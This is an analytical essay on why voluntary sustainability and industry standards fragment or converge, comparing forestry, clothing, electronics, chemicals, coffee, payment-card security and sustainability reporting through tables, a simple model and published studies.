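Fransen and Conzelmann examined eight conditions that earlier research had linked to fragmentation or cohesion, four of which describe the industry. A few large firms should find it easier to agree than thousands of small ones. Firms should also want the same kind of standard if bad publicity threatens them all equally, or if they make similar products for similar customers. They should be warier of a common standard if inspections could reveal trade secrets to competitors.

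The other four concern the first standard-setter in a field. Fransen and Conzelmann expected a field to split into several standards if that body let civil society groups, such as environmental campaigners and trade unions, help run it, if its standard was stringent (broad, specific and prescriptive), or if national governments had helped found the body. They expected a field to keep a single standard if international business associations backed the first standard-setter.

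To explain the outcomes, a condition must take one value in both fragmented industries and the opposite value in both cohesive ones.

| Condition | Forestry (several) | Clothing (several) | Electronics (one) | Chemicals (one) | Fits all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial concentration | Low | Low | High | High | Yes |
| Exposure to bad publicity | Uneven | Uneven | Uneven | Even | No |
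| Variety among firms | High | High | High | High | No |
| Inspections touch on trade secrets | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Civil society groups help run the first mover | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| First mover's stringency | Stringent | Mixed | Lenient | Lenient | Yes |
| Level at which the first mover began | Global | National | Global | National, with global aims | No |
| Business associations involved | No | No | No | Yes | No |

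Concentration, civil society involvement and stringency fit the outcomes in all four industries, though stringency fits less closely because the early clothing schemes varied in how strict they were. Business associations and exposure to bad publicity fit every industry except electronics, which got a single standard without the help that chemicals had from them. Both may still matter where they are present.

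Firms varied widely in every industry studied, so variety among firms can't explain why the outcomes differed. It may still matter, but the study can't test this because it includes no industry whose firms closely resemble one another. The table rates forestry's first mover as global, which is debatable because the text suggests that national negotiations helped to divide forestry as well as clothing.

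### Forestry: owners answer the campaigners

Environmental groups turned to private forestry standards after governments failed to agree. Turcotte and colleagues recount that the international timber organisation ITTO, created in 1986, rejected a proposal for timber certification, and that the 1992 United Nations conference on the environment ended without a forest convention. In 1993 the World Wildlife Fund and other groups founded FSC, together with some small timber producers and makers of expensive furniture.

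Owners whose forests already met high requirements rushed to join FSC, as did large companies with reputations to protect. Many other owners thought the rules impractical and costly, and objected to how little power FSC gave to business. The American Forest and Paper Association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in 1994 in direct response to FSC. In 1999, European forest owners founded PEFC, which eventually became the umbrella for such national schemes.

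The national schemes were at first less stringent than FSC, and critics accused them of greenwashing. They still drew potential users away from FSC. One study that Fransen and Conzelmann cited found that companies were much less likely to seek FSC certification if they knew of an industry-run alternative.

### Clothing: firms and campaigners both walk out

In the early 1990s Levi's, Nike and Reebok each wrote a code of conduct for their suppliers, after campaigners and journalists exposed conditions in garment factories. Few critics found the codes convincing. Officials in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands then brought companies and campaigners together to negotiate something stronger. Eight schemes appeared between 1995 and 2005.

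| Scheme | Who started or supported it |
|---|---|
| Fair Labor Association | American clothing and sportswear brands, with American campaign groups |
| Social Accountability International | A US social research institute, with brands and retailers |
| Ethical Trading Initiative | British retailers, charities and trade unions |
| Fair Wear Foundation | Two trade associations, Dutch unions and the Clean Clothes Campaign |
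| Worker Rights Consortium | American students, trade unions and campaign groups |
| Worldwide Responsible Apparel Production | American clothing manufacturers |
| Business Social Compliance Initiative | A European retailers' association |
| Initiative Clause Sociale | French retailers, including Carrefour and Casino |

Some parties left the early clothing schemes because they found them too lenient, and others because they found them too strict, so stringency alone didn't split the industry. Trade unions withdrew from the talks that led to the Fair Labor Association, and some campaigners thought it too lax on living wages and on publishing what inspectors found. In 1999 students and unions founded the Worker Rights Consortium, which gives companies no say in how it is run. In the Netherlands, large retailers left the Fair Wear negotiations because they thought the scheme too burdensome,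 and later supported the Business Social Compliance Initiative.

*Minding their own business* (Fransen 2010) found that seven of the eight clothing schemes competed for the same brands and retailers. The exception was the Worker Rights Consortium, which worked with universities. The schemes' own staff sometimes describe the field as a friendly division of labour, with each scheme serving a particular country or type of company. Fransen found some support for this, since sportswear brands favoured the Fair Labor Association and big retailers favoured the business-run schemes. But many companies joined foreign schemes, and several schemes recruited abroad.

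### Electronics and chemicals: big firms move first

Companies including Hewlett-Packard (HP), Dell and IBM created the Electronics Code of Conduct in 2004, and the Electronics Industry Citizenship Coalition later ran it. The companies worried that a scandal at a supplier would damage their reputations. But no large campaign network yet specialised in conditions at electronics factories, so they could write the code largely by themselves. The code resembled HP's existing supplier policy. It didn't refer to the conventions of the International Labour Organization or require a living wage, and its wording on the right to form unions was weak.

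Campaigners became more interested in the industry afterwards. The coalition offered them an advisory role, which they refused because it gave them too little influence. HP and other firms that wanted to work with campaigners did so individually and had no need to leave the coalition, so it did not split as the clothing firms had.

In chemicals, the pressure came from accidents. A plant at Seveso, Italy, released toxic chemicals in 1976, and a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the mistakes of careless ones.

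Responsible Care began in Canada, and the American chemical association adopted it in October 1989. The association required its members to take part, so small firms joined as well. Large multinationals led the programme, and an international council of chemical associations coordinated its spread. Some national programmes, including the Canadian and American ones, let outside panels comment and help with monitoring, but the panels don't decide the rules.

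A Canadian case study in *Voluntary Codes* notes that in many countries a firm can belong to the chemical association without adopting Responsible Care. The case for calling Responsible Care a single standard is therefore strongest in countries such as Canada and the United States, where the association requires members to adopt it.

### Why a strict first mover invites a rival

Companies gain different amounts from the same certificate. A furniture retailer that campaigners have picketed gains much more from their approval than a forest owner whose name shoppers don't know, though the forest owner may pay as much for the changes certification requires.

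Suppose a strict standard costs each firm 3, and is worth 6 to the retailer and 2 to the owner. The retailer joins and the owner stays out. If customers begin to ask for some kind of certificate, the owner has a reason to support a lenient standard that costs 1 and is worth 1.5, and the field then has two standards.

Now suppose the lenient standard comes first and is worth 3 to the retailer. Both firms gain by joining it, the retailer by 2 and the owner by 0.5. The retailer may wish the standard were stricter, but it can add its own measures, as HP did. A lenient first standard can more easily keep a field under one standard because firms that exceed its requirements can remain members, while firms that fall short of a strict standard lose their certificates. In the switching model, a lenient standard keeps the fit gap small for nearly every firm.

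Campaigners tend to make a standard stricter because they have specific aims, such as a living wage or the protection of old forests. They have less chance to do so in a concentrated industry, where a few large firms can agree on a text and keep them out. When an industry has thousands of firms, campaigners can usually find some that are willing to start a scheme with them. The three conditions therefore look more like parts of one process than separate causes.

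Fransen and Conzelmann point out some exceptions. The Ethical Trading Initiative includes campaigners but is not particularly strict, and PEFC and the Business Social Compliance Initiative show that business-led standards need not be low.

### How much can four industries show?

Fransen and Conzelmann call their study a "plausibility probe" and do not claim to have tested their ideas formally. With eight conditions and only four industries, they could not rank the causes or work out exactly how they interact. They also treated each industry's structure as fixed, so the study cannot show what happens when an industry consolidates. Because forestry and clothing both split early, they had no case in which an industry had only one standard for years before a rival appeared.

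If chance alone decided whether a condition fit each industry's outcome, like a coin toss, each condition would have a 1 in 16 chance of fitting all four in the expected direction. Of the eight conditions, an average of 0.5 would do so. Three did, which is more than luck would easily explain. But the researchers knew the outcomes when they rated the conditions, and the three that fit are related to one another. None of the industries combined high concentration with a strict first mover, or low concentration with a lenient one, so we can't tell from these cases whether a strict standard would have survived alone in chemicals, or whether a lenient one would have united the forest owners.

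The result also depends on which standard counts as the first. Turcotte and colleagues begin their history of forestry standards in 1941, when the American timber industry launched the Tree Farm System. It dealt mainly with fire prevention, and a US Forest Service official suspected that its purpose was to ward off regulation. If this was the first mover, forestry began with a lenient standard run by business and still ended up divided. Fransen and Conzelmann could fairly reply that the Tree Farm System covered one country and never aimed to be a global standard. Similarly, clothing companies had their own codes in the early 1990s, before the joint schemes, but those codes fall outside Fransen and Conzelmann's definition.

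### A second comparison, with coffee

Turcotte and colleagues compared forestry with clothing and coffee. Forestry was classed as fragmented in the first study, but it is the most consolidated of their three fields, since dozens of possible standards had shrunk to a near-duopoly.

| Field | Number of standards | Who pays for the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Forestry | Two main ones | Logging companies, many of them powerful |
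| Coffee | Seven or eight | Growers, most of them small |
| Clothing | More than 20 | Suppliers, usually weaker than their customers |

The clothing total is higher than the eight in the other study, probably because Turcotte and colleagues also take single-company codes into account.

Their explanation also depends on who pays when standards overlap, a factor missing from the four-industry study. In clothing, the brands choose the standards, and the factories that pay for the repeated inspections have little power to object. In forestry, large logging companies pay for the duplication themselves and can press for fewer standards. The national forestry schemes were also easy to combine under PEFC because each had its own territory. Environmental groups mostly united behind FSC, while labour campaigners in clothing disagreed about how much influence companies should have.

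This account is plausible, but it covers only three fields, so it has the same weakness as the first study. It also explains why forestry has few standards better than it explains why forestry has two rather than one. If powerful firms resent paying for two certificates, they have had a long time to push for a single one, yet many forest owners still hold both.

Concentration among buyers does not seem to be enough to produce a single standard when others have already written the first ones. A few multinationals, such as Nestlé and Kraft, bought much of the world's coffee, yet coffee still ended up with several standards, the earliest from activists and small producers. But coffee growing is highly dispersed, so whether the industry counts as concentrated depends on the stage of the supply chain.

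Turcotte and colleagues also think that fields learned from one another. Campaigners and firms in forestry may have chosen a jointly governed body because earlier attempts in coffee and clothing had disappointed them, and clothing campaigners later copied the FSC model. The electronics firms wrote their code in 2004, after years of conflict between the clothing schemes, and may have kept campaigners at a distance because they had seen that conflict. If so, the four industries are not independent cases, and the evidence for each condition is weaker than the table suggests.

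### What did a single standard achieve in chemicals?

A lenient standard can unite an industry without changing it much. Responsible Care is the best evidence, because American law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year.

King and Lenox followed about 1,500 American chemical firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous a spill would be, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production, and measured how far its actual emissions differed from the prediction.

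Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members also cut their relative emissions more slowly than other firms. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members.

The difference in improvement between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That comparison could draw only on the few firms that joined or left during those years. Their data therefore give stronger support to the claim that membership did not speed up improvement than to the claim that membership slowed it down.

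The programme's design made weak results likely. Its codes required management practices but set no emission levels. A firm could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to comply.

King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which other research had judged highly successful. That industry had fewer companies, and they competed less. Its private body could also report a bad plant to the government regulator, which could shut the plant down.

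A later paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, questions how much the emissions study could show, because firms choose whether to join. If those that find pollution hardest to cut are the keenest to look responsible, members will improve slowly whatever the programme does. The paper also criticises the output data, because a plant whose production fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. To separate the programme's effect from differences between firms that join and firms that don't, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used factors that make a company likely to join but shouldn't directly affect pollution at a given plant, such as the circumstances of the company's other plants. They still found no evidence that membership reduced pollution, and some signs that it increased it.

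Membership does appear to reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

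A firm has stronger reasons of its own to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions. An explosion destroys its property and attracts press coverage, while a slow release of solvent may do neither. The threat of accidents had also brought the industry together. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one firm's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after a major crisis, and less after the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. So the companies seem to have got much of the protection they wanted.

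From 2005, the American association tried to strengthen the programme by requiring certification by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on average emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. These results don't prove that the audits were useless, but if the codes require little, an auditor can only confirm that a firm meets those low requirements.

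### Did rivalry produce better standards?

In forestry, competition seems to have made the laxer standards stricter. In 1999, after a claim that the Sustainable Forestry Initiative was equivalent to FSC, Home Depot commissioned an independent study, which concluded that FSC was superior. The Initiative then revised its rules substantially. Swedish and Finnish studies put similar pressure on PEFC. This happened because campaigners kept comparing the standards in public and some large buyers took notice. Without them, forest owners could have chosen the cheaper certificate.

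The evidence from clothing is less encouraging. Fransen describes two blocs, a larger one that is less stringent and a smaller, more loosely connected one that is more stringent. The schemes' labour standards tended to rise on paper, but companies increasingly preferred schemes in which business controlled the inspections. A clothing brand could therefore sign up to better rules while facing weaker checks on whether its suppliers followed them.

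Neither arrangement is clearly better for workers or forests. A strict standard may change more at each firm that adopts it, while a lenient one reaches more firms. Comparing them requires knowing both how many firms each covers and how much it changes their practices. The chemical studies measure this for one lenient standard, but no one has measured what a strict standard would have achieved in the same industry.

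### Have the outcomes lasted?

The forestry split has proved durable. Neither FSC nor PEFC has absorbed the other. In clothing, too, no scheme has become dominant.

Electronics looked the most likely to split into several standards. In 2012 Apple announced that the Fair Labor Association would inspect the factories of Foxconn, its main manufacturer, and HP endorsed Social Accountability International. Fransen and Conzelmann warned that the industry could fragment if other companies followed. But Apple and HP stayed in the electronics coalition, which took the name Responsible Business Alliance in 2017 and admitted companies from other industries that use electronics, such as carmakers and toy makers. Its members could use a stricter scheme for their most exposed suppliers and the common code for the rest.

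## Can a field with several standards be brought together later?

In the mid-2000s six rival standards organisations in the clothing industry, including the Fair Labor Association, the Fair Wear Foundation and the Worker Rights Consortium, began negotiating a common standard and joint audits (Helmerich and Kaan, 2013, *Transnational Business Governance Interaction and Competition between Standard-Setting Initiatives*). They could not agree on whether factories should pay the legal minimum wage or a living wage, and none of them could impose a settlement on the others. The talks still led to regular contact, and two of the six, Social Accountability International and the Ethical Trading Initiative, became official partners.

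Coffee, payment cards and sustainability reporting have each moved further than clothing, in different ways.

### Coffee: common rules, separate labels

Different groups created coffee certificates for different purposes. Fairtrade grew out of an alternative trade movement that began in the 1960s, and it offers small, poor growers a price premium. Organic labels came from groups worried about pesticides. The Dutch retailer Ahold and development charities created Utz for large roasters and supermarkets, and the Rainforest Alliance courted similar companies in the United States.

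In *The emergence of a standards market*, Reinecke, Manning and von Hagen (2012) found that the standards behind these certificates had converged on similar procedures but still differed in what they offered buyers. One label could offer a supermarket a guaranteed premium for growers, for example, while another offered a large supply of certified beans.

Many of the common rules come from the ISEAL Alliance, an association of standard-setters that grew out of discussions in 1999. Its members include Fairtrade, the Rainforest Alliance and the Forest Stewardship Council. ISEAL writes meta-standards, which cover how a member should develop its standard, check compliance and evaluate the results (Fransen 2015, *The politics of meta-governance in transnational private sustainability governance*). The meta-standards do not rank the members.

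Competing standards can also share a base in international treaties. Fiorini, Schleifer and Taimasova (2017), in *Social and Environmental Standards*, found that 130 of 210 voluntary standards cited the International Labour Organization's 1930 convention on forced labour, while only 33 mentioned the Convention on Biological Diversity. The standards' social requirements also overlapped more than their environmental ones, which suggests that rivals agree more easily where governments have already agreed on a text.

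This arrangement is stable partly because it suits the standard-setters. Common rules make each label more credible to shops and to the governments that fund many labels, and separate attributes give each label its own customers. ISEAL also can't push its members to merge, because it depends on them.

The switching model gives a further reason. In that model, a user benefits only from others on the same standard. Suppose common rules also give it a fraction *c* of that benefit from users of the rival standard, for example because auditors learn one set of procedures. The user now switches only when the rival's share passes

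1/2 + *d*/(2*b*(1 − *c*)).

With a network benefit *b* of 4 and a fit gap *d* of 1, the threshold is 62.5% when *c* is 0, 75% when *c* is 0.5, and 100% when *c* is 0.75, at which point nobody switches. Making rival standards more compatible can therefore keep a field divided, because users get most of the benefits of a common standard while keeping the one they prefer.

In coffee, *c* was probably low. Growers usually help pay for certification, so those with several certificates paid several times. In 2011 Utz, Fairtrade and the Rainforest Alliance agreed to try shared training for auditors and look for ways to reduce the overlap. The main obstacle was that Utz and the Rainforest Alliance used similar independent audit firms, while Fairtrade kept its own auditing organisation. By 2017 Utz and the Rainforest Alliance were merging, partly to spare farmers repeated audits, but Fairtrade remained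 separate.

### Meta-standards attract rivals too

A meta-standard may not provide neutral coordination for a divided field. Fransen studied coffee and cocoa through 35 interviews, most of them from 2011 to 2013, and found five organisations trying to coordinate the same standards.

| Initiative | Who led it | What they wanted | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAL | The standard-setters | Credibility and funding | Wrote rules for setting and checking standards |
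| 4C (Common Code for the Coffee Community) | Coffee roasters, growers and campaigners, convened by a German aid agency | A secure supply of coffee | Set minimum requirements for growers |
| IDH (Dutch Sustainable Trade Initiative) | Food brands and charities, with Dutch government money | Faster certification | Funded projects and planned talks between standard-setters |
| Global Social Compliance Programme | Retailers, including Carrefour and Wal-Mart | Protection for their reputations | Scored standards against a reference text |
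| CEN cocoa standard | Europe's technical standards bodies | A single European text | Drafted minimum requirements for cocoa |

The sponsors disagreed about which problem they were trying to solve. Food brands feared running short of coffee and cocoa, so they wanted more farms certified quickly and cheaply. Retailers wanted to know which labels they could safely put on their shelves. The standard-setters wanted protection from weaker competitors. Each group therefore backed a different solution, and the mix of interests that had produced several standards also produced several meta-standards.

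Relations between the five varied. When the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) considered a cocoa standard, ISEAL lobbied against it, arguing that it would be less strict than existing labels and would confuse consumers. CEN went ahead in 2012, and ISEAL joined the drafting because it did not want to be left out. ISEAL also declined an offer to put all its members through the retailers' scoring process, though the two later agreed to use a common source for their initial data.

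4C shows how a meta-standard can become another competing standard. Its founders presented it as a first step towards stricter certificates, but a roaster could stop there and count the coffee towards its sustainability target. Fransen chose coffee and cocoa partly because each had an extra initiative of its own, so they are extreme cases, but three of the five initiatives covered most farm products.

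Nobody in coffee could end the competition between standards. The big roasters had the most influence, but they did not own the labels and couldn't make them merge. An IDH representative proposed to "lock the door" on the standard-setters until they agreed. The standard-setters gave up little to coexist, mainly some freedom over procedure and the right to criticise one another in public.

### Payment cards: the owners of the rival rules combine them

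Card companies had the power that the coffee roasters lacked. Shops that accept cards handle numbers that thieves can use, so each card company had its own security rules for them. A shop that took several brands of card had to satisfy each company's rules.

On 7 September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa announced a joint council to manage the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard already existed, and the council's first action was to issue version 1.1, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). Ogg (2006) reported in *Credit card companies form security council* that this was the first time all five had agreed on a single framework.

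The companies merged the requirements and the audit procedures and agreed to recognise the same approved assessors, but they did not merge enforcement. Each company remained responsible for its own compliance programme, and the PCI Security Standards Council says that each founder writes the standard into that programme's technical requirements. American Banker also reported in 2006 that the council would manage the standard and the card networks would enforce it among their users.

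Contracts make this enforcement possible without a law. A shop typically accepts cards through an agreement with a bank or payment processor, which must follow the card networks' rules. A shop that refuses the standard risks losing its ability to take cards, so most shops have little choice but to comply.

The five companies gave up separate control of the text and now share ownership of the council equally. They probably lost little by adopting the same rules, because shoppers rarely choose a card for the security rules it imposes on shops, and all five companies lose when thieves steal card data. In the switching model, the fit gap between their rules was small. The clothing schemes had a much larger gap because their members disagreed about how much workers should earn.

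Shops had less say in the outcome than the card companies, which own the council. Shops can join it, comment on drafts, and elect or serve on a board of advisers. The founding announcement promised lower costs for everyone involved, but that was a forecast by the companies that stood to gain from the standard.

A large buyer can therefore unite a field more easily if it also controls the rival standards. The coffee roasters did not control them, whereas the card companies wrote the rules and controlled access to the service every user needed.

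### Sustainability reporting: one board absorbs several frameworks

In the 2010s, companies that wanted to report on climate or social issues could choose from several voluntary frameworks. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) covered climate risk. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) wrote separate measures for each industry, and the Climate Disclosure Standards Board had its own framework.

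In November 2021, at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, the IFRS Foundation set up the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to write a global baseline (IPE). The Foundation already oversaw the accounting standards that most countries use, so the new board had credibility with investors from the start. The board took in all three frameworks. The climate task force handed its monitoring work to the board, and SASB became part of the Foundation, which is still revising SASB's industry measures.

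The board published its first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 covers sustainability risks and opportunities in general, and IFRS S2 covers climate. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, endorsed them that year, which encouraged adoption in the 130 jurisdictions it represents. But only governments and regulators can require companies to use them.

By 22 July 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards and another 11 planned to, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). Earlier S&P Global counts (2026) put the number of adopters at 21 on 1 January and 28 on 22 April. Asia Pacific is ahead of other regions, according to research by the accountancy body ACCA, described in *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA* (Umesh, 2026).

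These totals include voluntary adoption, and other counts use different definitions. In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36 jurisdictions, including those still finalising their plans. IPE reported around that time that only 14 had made binding decisions to adopt both standards. TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) puts the number taking steps towards mandatory use at close to 50. All these counts are far below the number of jurisdictions that require the Foundation's accounting standards.

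Some countries also change the text. Australia removed references to industry-specific climate measures, while Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria and Singapore adopted the text unchanged. Brazil, an early adopter, had made reporting compulsory from 2026, but in June it moved to a "comply or explain" rule, which lets companies opt out if they give their reasons.

New Zealand shows how network benefits can lead a country that already has its own rules towards a shared standard. It has required climate reports under a national standard since 2023. In June 2026 its standard-setter proposed a replacement based on IFRS S2, partly because Australia's standard is already based on IFRS S2 and investors treat the two countries as a "single regional investment market". The new version would not become compulsory until 2033. In accounting, too, small countries responded most to their trading partners.

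The EU has kept its own European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which differ from the ISSB standards mainly in what companies must report. Suppose a factory pollutes a river. Under the ISSB standards, its owner reports the pollution if it could affect the company's finances, for example through fines or lost customers. The EU standards also cover serious harm to the river itself, even if it never costs the company anything. This broader test is called double materiality.

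In April 2026 EU regulators suggested aligning their standards more closely with the ISSB's, so that companies could combine both sets of disclosures in one report. French business groups and others objected that this could give financial topics greater weight than a company's effects on the world, and regulators dropped the plan within weeks. The revised EU standards, adopted on 3 July, bring some technical rules closer to the ISSB's but keep double materiality. They also apply to far fewer companies, because the EU narrowed its reporting law in March.

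The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) also remains separate. Its standards cover a company's effects on the economy, the environment and people, and are meant for a wider audience than investors. GRI and the ISSB have had a cooperation agreement since 2022. In May 2026 they announced that they would look for more common disclosures and for ways to use the two sets of standards together. Like the coffee labels, the two sets have common elements and separate purposes.

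The United States has no federal standard in force. The SEC adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024, but lawsuits kept them from taking effect, and in May 2026 it proposed to rescind them. From 10 November 2026, a California law requires large companies to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. They must add emissions from their supply chains from 2027. A court has suspended a second California law, on climate-related financial risk. California's regulator accepts IFRS S2, the ISSB's climate standard, as a framework for climate reports, so companies can use it there without federal support.

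China based its standards on the ISSB's but adopted double materiality, so it may be the most important test of whether the two approaches can be combined.

The IFRS Foundation could therefore end only part of the competition. It absorbed frameworks written mainly for investors, because their owners were willing to hand them over, but it could not absorb the EU's standards, which are backed by law, or GRI's, which serve other readers. The absorbed frameworks lost their independence, and users who cared about companies' effects on the world got a baseline that leaves out much of that subject. *Global sustainability reporting edges towards uniform standards, study finds* (Umesh, 2026) describes research showing that many large companies are moving towards the ISSB and EU standards. That would leave fewer competing standards, but probably more than one.

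### Does rivalry raise standards or lower them?

If rivalry makes standards better, a merger may do harm. If it makes them laxer, a merger may help.

Coffee gives some support to the view that rivalry lowers standards. By 2009 Tchibo and Nestlé had verified more than 500,000 tons of coffee under 4C's lenient code, while Utz and Fairtrade together had certified 471,000 tons worldwide. However, these volumes don't show that the stricter labels weakened their rules. Some of the 4C coffee might otherwise have met no standard at all, in which case the lenient code was an improvement.

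Fiorini and colleagues report that markets with more standards have a broader range of requirements, which they attribute to standard-setters trying to stand out. For example, two standards for bananas in Mexico contain 263 requirements, while 13 standards for tea in China contain 474. But a list drawn from 13 standards will usually be longer than one drawn from two, even if no single standard is strict, and a grower has to meet only the standards it joins, so the figures are better evidence of variety than of rising quality.

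Helmerich and Kaan compared garments, toys and coffee, drawing on about 106 interviews, and concluded that a more coherent standard across a whole industry comes with weaker rules and less monitoring. Toys had an industry-wide standard, while garments stayed divided. Their paper was an early draft covering only three industries, and it is unclear which way the cause runs. A single standard may face less pressure to improve, or companies may unite only around a standard that requires little of them, as they did in chemicals.

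In forestry, rivalry raised standards because campaigners and a large retailer compared the certificates in public. The coffee labels have promised not to criticise one another, which removes some of that pressure. When a German magazine judged Fairtrade fairer than its competitors, ISEAL members, including Fairtrade's rivals, issued a joint statement against the comparison. The retailers' scoring programme could have provided independent comparisons, but campaigners criticised its reference text on wages, working hours and the freedom to form unions. If that text is weak, a high score is little evidence that a standard is good.

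Law can also raise voluntary standards. More than 30 laws and regulations now require companies to look for human rights or environmental harm in their supply chains and act on what they find, a process called due diligence. *How Due Diligence Transforms Private Sustainability Governance* (Marx and Otteburn, 2026) examines how these laws affected the Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS). Four organisations from Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan began combining their organic textile standards in 2002 and launched the common version as GOTS in 2006.

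Marx and Otteburn compared every version of GOTS since then. The 2020 edition had a single requirement on human rights. The 2023 edition had a full section on due diligence and much more detailed rules on wages, forced labour and unions. GOTS then asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to check the standard against international guidance. The 2023 edition fully met four of the nine overarching criteria. By Marx and Otteburn's own scoring, a later draft met eight.

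Among more than 500 comments on the last two revisions, Marx and Otteburn found none from a business that sought to weaken a due diligence requirement. A company that must already meet a legal duty pays little extra when its certificate includes the same duty, and it gains if its competitors have to meet it too. In the earlier example of the furniture retailer and the forest owner, the owner stayed out of the strict standard because it cost 3 and was worth only 2. If the law already required practices costing 2, the strict standard would add only 1 to the owner's costs, and the owner would gain by joining. The lenient certificate would lose much of its appeal because it would confirm little more than compliance with the law.

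The evidence comes from one leading standard whose managers wanted to sell help with legal compliance. Competition from other textile standards and a fraud involving Indian organic cotton, which GOTS investigated in 2020, may also have encouraged the changes. The OECD found that two other textile schemes were also partly aligned and a third was not aligned at all. It is too early to know whether they will improve.

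The EU has since weakened its main due diligence law. Marx and Otteburn expect GOTS to keep its stricter rules anyway, which would make voluntary standards a safeguard when governments weaken their laws. But some companies accepted those rules because they expected the law to require the same, and they now have less reason to defend them when GOTS is next revised.

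## Which drivers of dominance hold up across the fields?

The histories of accounting, forestry and the other fields suggest seven possible drivers of a single dominant standard. The table rates each driver in ten fields, the original nine plus payment cards. "Partly" means a driver was weak or affected only some users, and a question mark means too little evidence to judge.

| Field | Outcome | Outside power requires it | Strong network benefits | Concentrated industry | One accepted standard-setter | Lenient or general wording | Auditors or a profession profit | Even exposure to scandal |
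|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | One in most countries | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | ? |
| Quality management | One | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Records management | One for concepts | Partly | ? | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | ? |
| Electronics | One | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
| Chemicals | One | Partly | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
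| Payment cards | One | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Forestry | Two | Partly | ? | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Clothing | Several | No | ? | No | No | Partly | ? | No |
| Coffee | Several | No | ? | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | ? |
| Sustainability reporting | Several | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | ? | ? |

In chemicals, the outside power is the national trade association, which in some countries requires its members to follow Responsible Care. In payment cards, the concentrated industry is the five card companies that own the standard, not the many shops that must follow it. Others could reasonably rate several of these drivers differently, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each field turned out, which could bias the ratings.

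Only the column for a single accepted standard-setter matches every outcome. All six fields with one standard have such a body, and none of the other four does. But this is almost true by definition, because people who share a standard nearly always accept the body that writes it. A more informative test is whether an established standard-setter can come to dominate a new subject. Being established seems to help, but it isn't enough. ISO succeeded in environmental management but apparently not with its certifiable standard for records, and the IFRS Foundation has only partly succeeded in sustainability reporting.

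Network benefits, economists' main explanation for dominance, are the most uncertain of the drivers. Researchers have estimated them for countries adopting IFRS and found signs of them in the spread of ISO 9000, but there is little comparable evidence for the other fields.

### Comparing cases that are nearly alike

The ten fields differ in too many ways for the table to isolate any one driver. Comparing pairs of cases that are mostly alike comes closer.

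ISO 14001 and the EU's EMAS scheme appeared about a year apart and offered the same kind of European company an audited system for managing its environmental effects. The main difference was that EMAS was stricter. According to ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute, it also requires an initial environmental review, active employee involvement and public disclosure of information. In May 2026, EMAS had 4,450 registered organisations with 20,458 sites (European Commission, *EMAS*, 2026). ISO 14001 covered 1,176,389 sites at the end of 2024, according to GlobalSTD. This comparison exaggerates ISO 14001's lead, because ISO 14001 is used worldwide and EMAS is mostly European. But ISO 14001 also outnumbered EMAS in Germany, Britain, France and Sweden (Bracke and Albrecht, *Competing Environmental Management Standards*, 2007).

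Companies that had already done the extra work left EMAS too. *What next with EMAS?* followed 30 companies that had an EMAS system in 1997. By 2002 more than half had left. Thirteen of those switched to ISO 14001, and the rest gave up external audits of their environmental management. The cost of getting started can't explain these departures, since the companies had already paid it. They probably found that the stricter scheme brought them too little in return each year.

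Comparing ISO 14001 with EMAS does not fully isolate the effect of stringency, because ISO 14001 also had wider reach. The EU never made EMAS compulsory, but government support has sustained it. According to the German Environment Agency, Germany aimed to have 5,000 EMAS sites by 2030 and already had 5,510 in 2025. That is roughly a quarter of all EMAS sites.

Small and large countries considering IFRS faced the same text from the same board in the same years, but they differed in how much they needed foreign investors and trading partners to understand their companies' accounts. Ramanna and Sletten found that a large rise in network benefits moved the smallest countries almost half a step towards full adoption and barely moved the largest. This is the best evidence that network benefits matter more when the home market is small.

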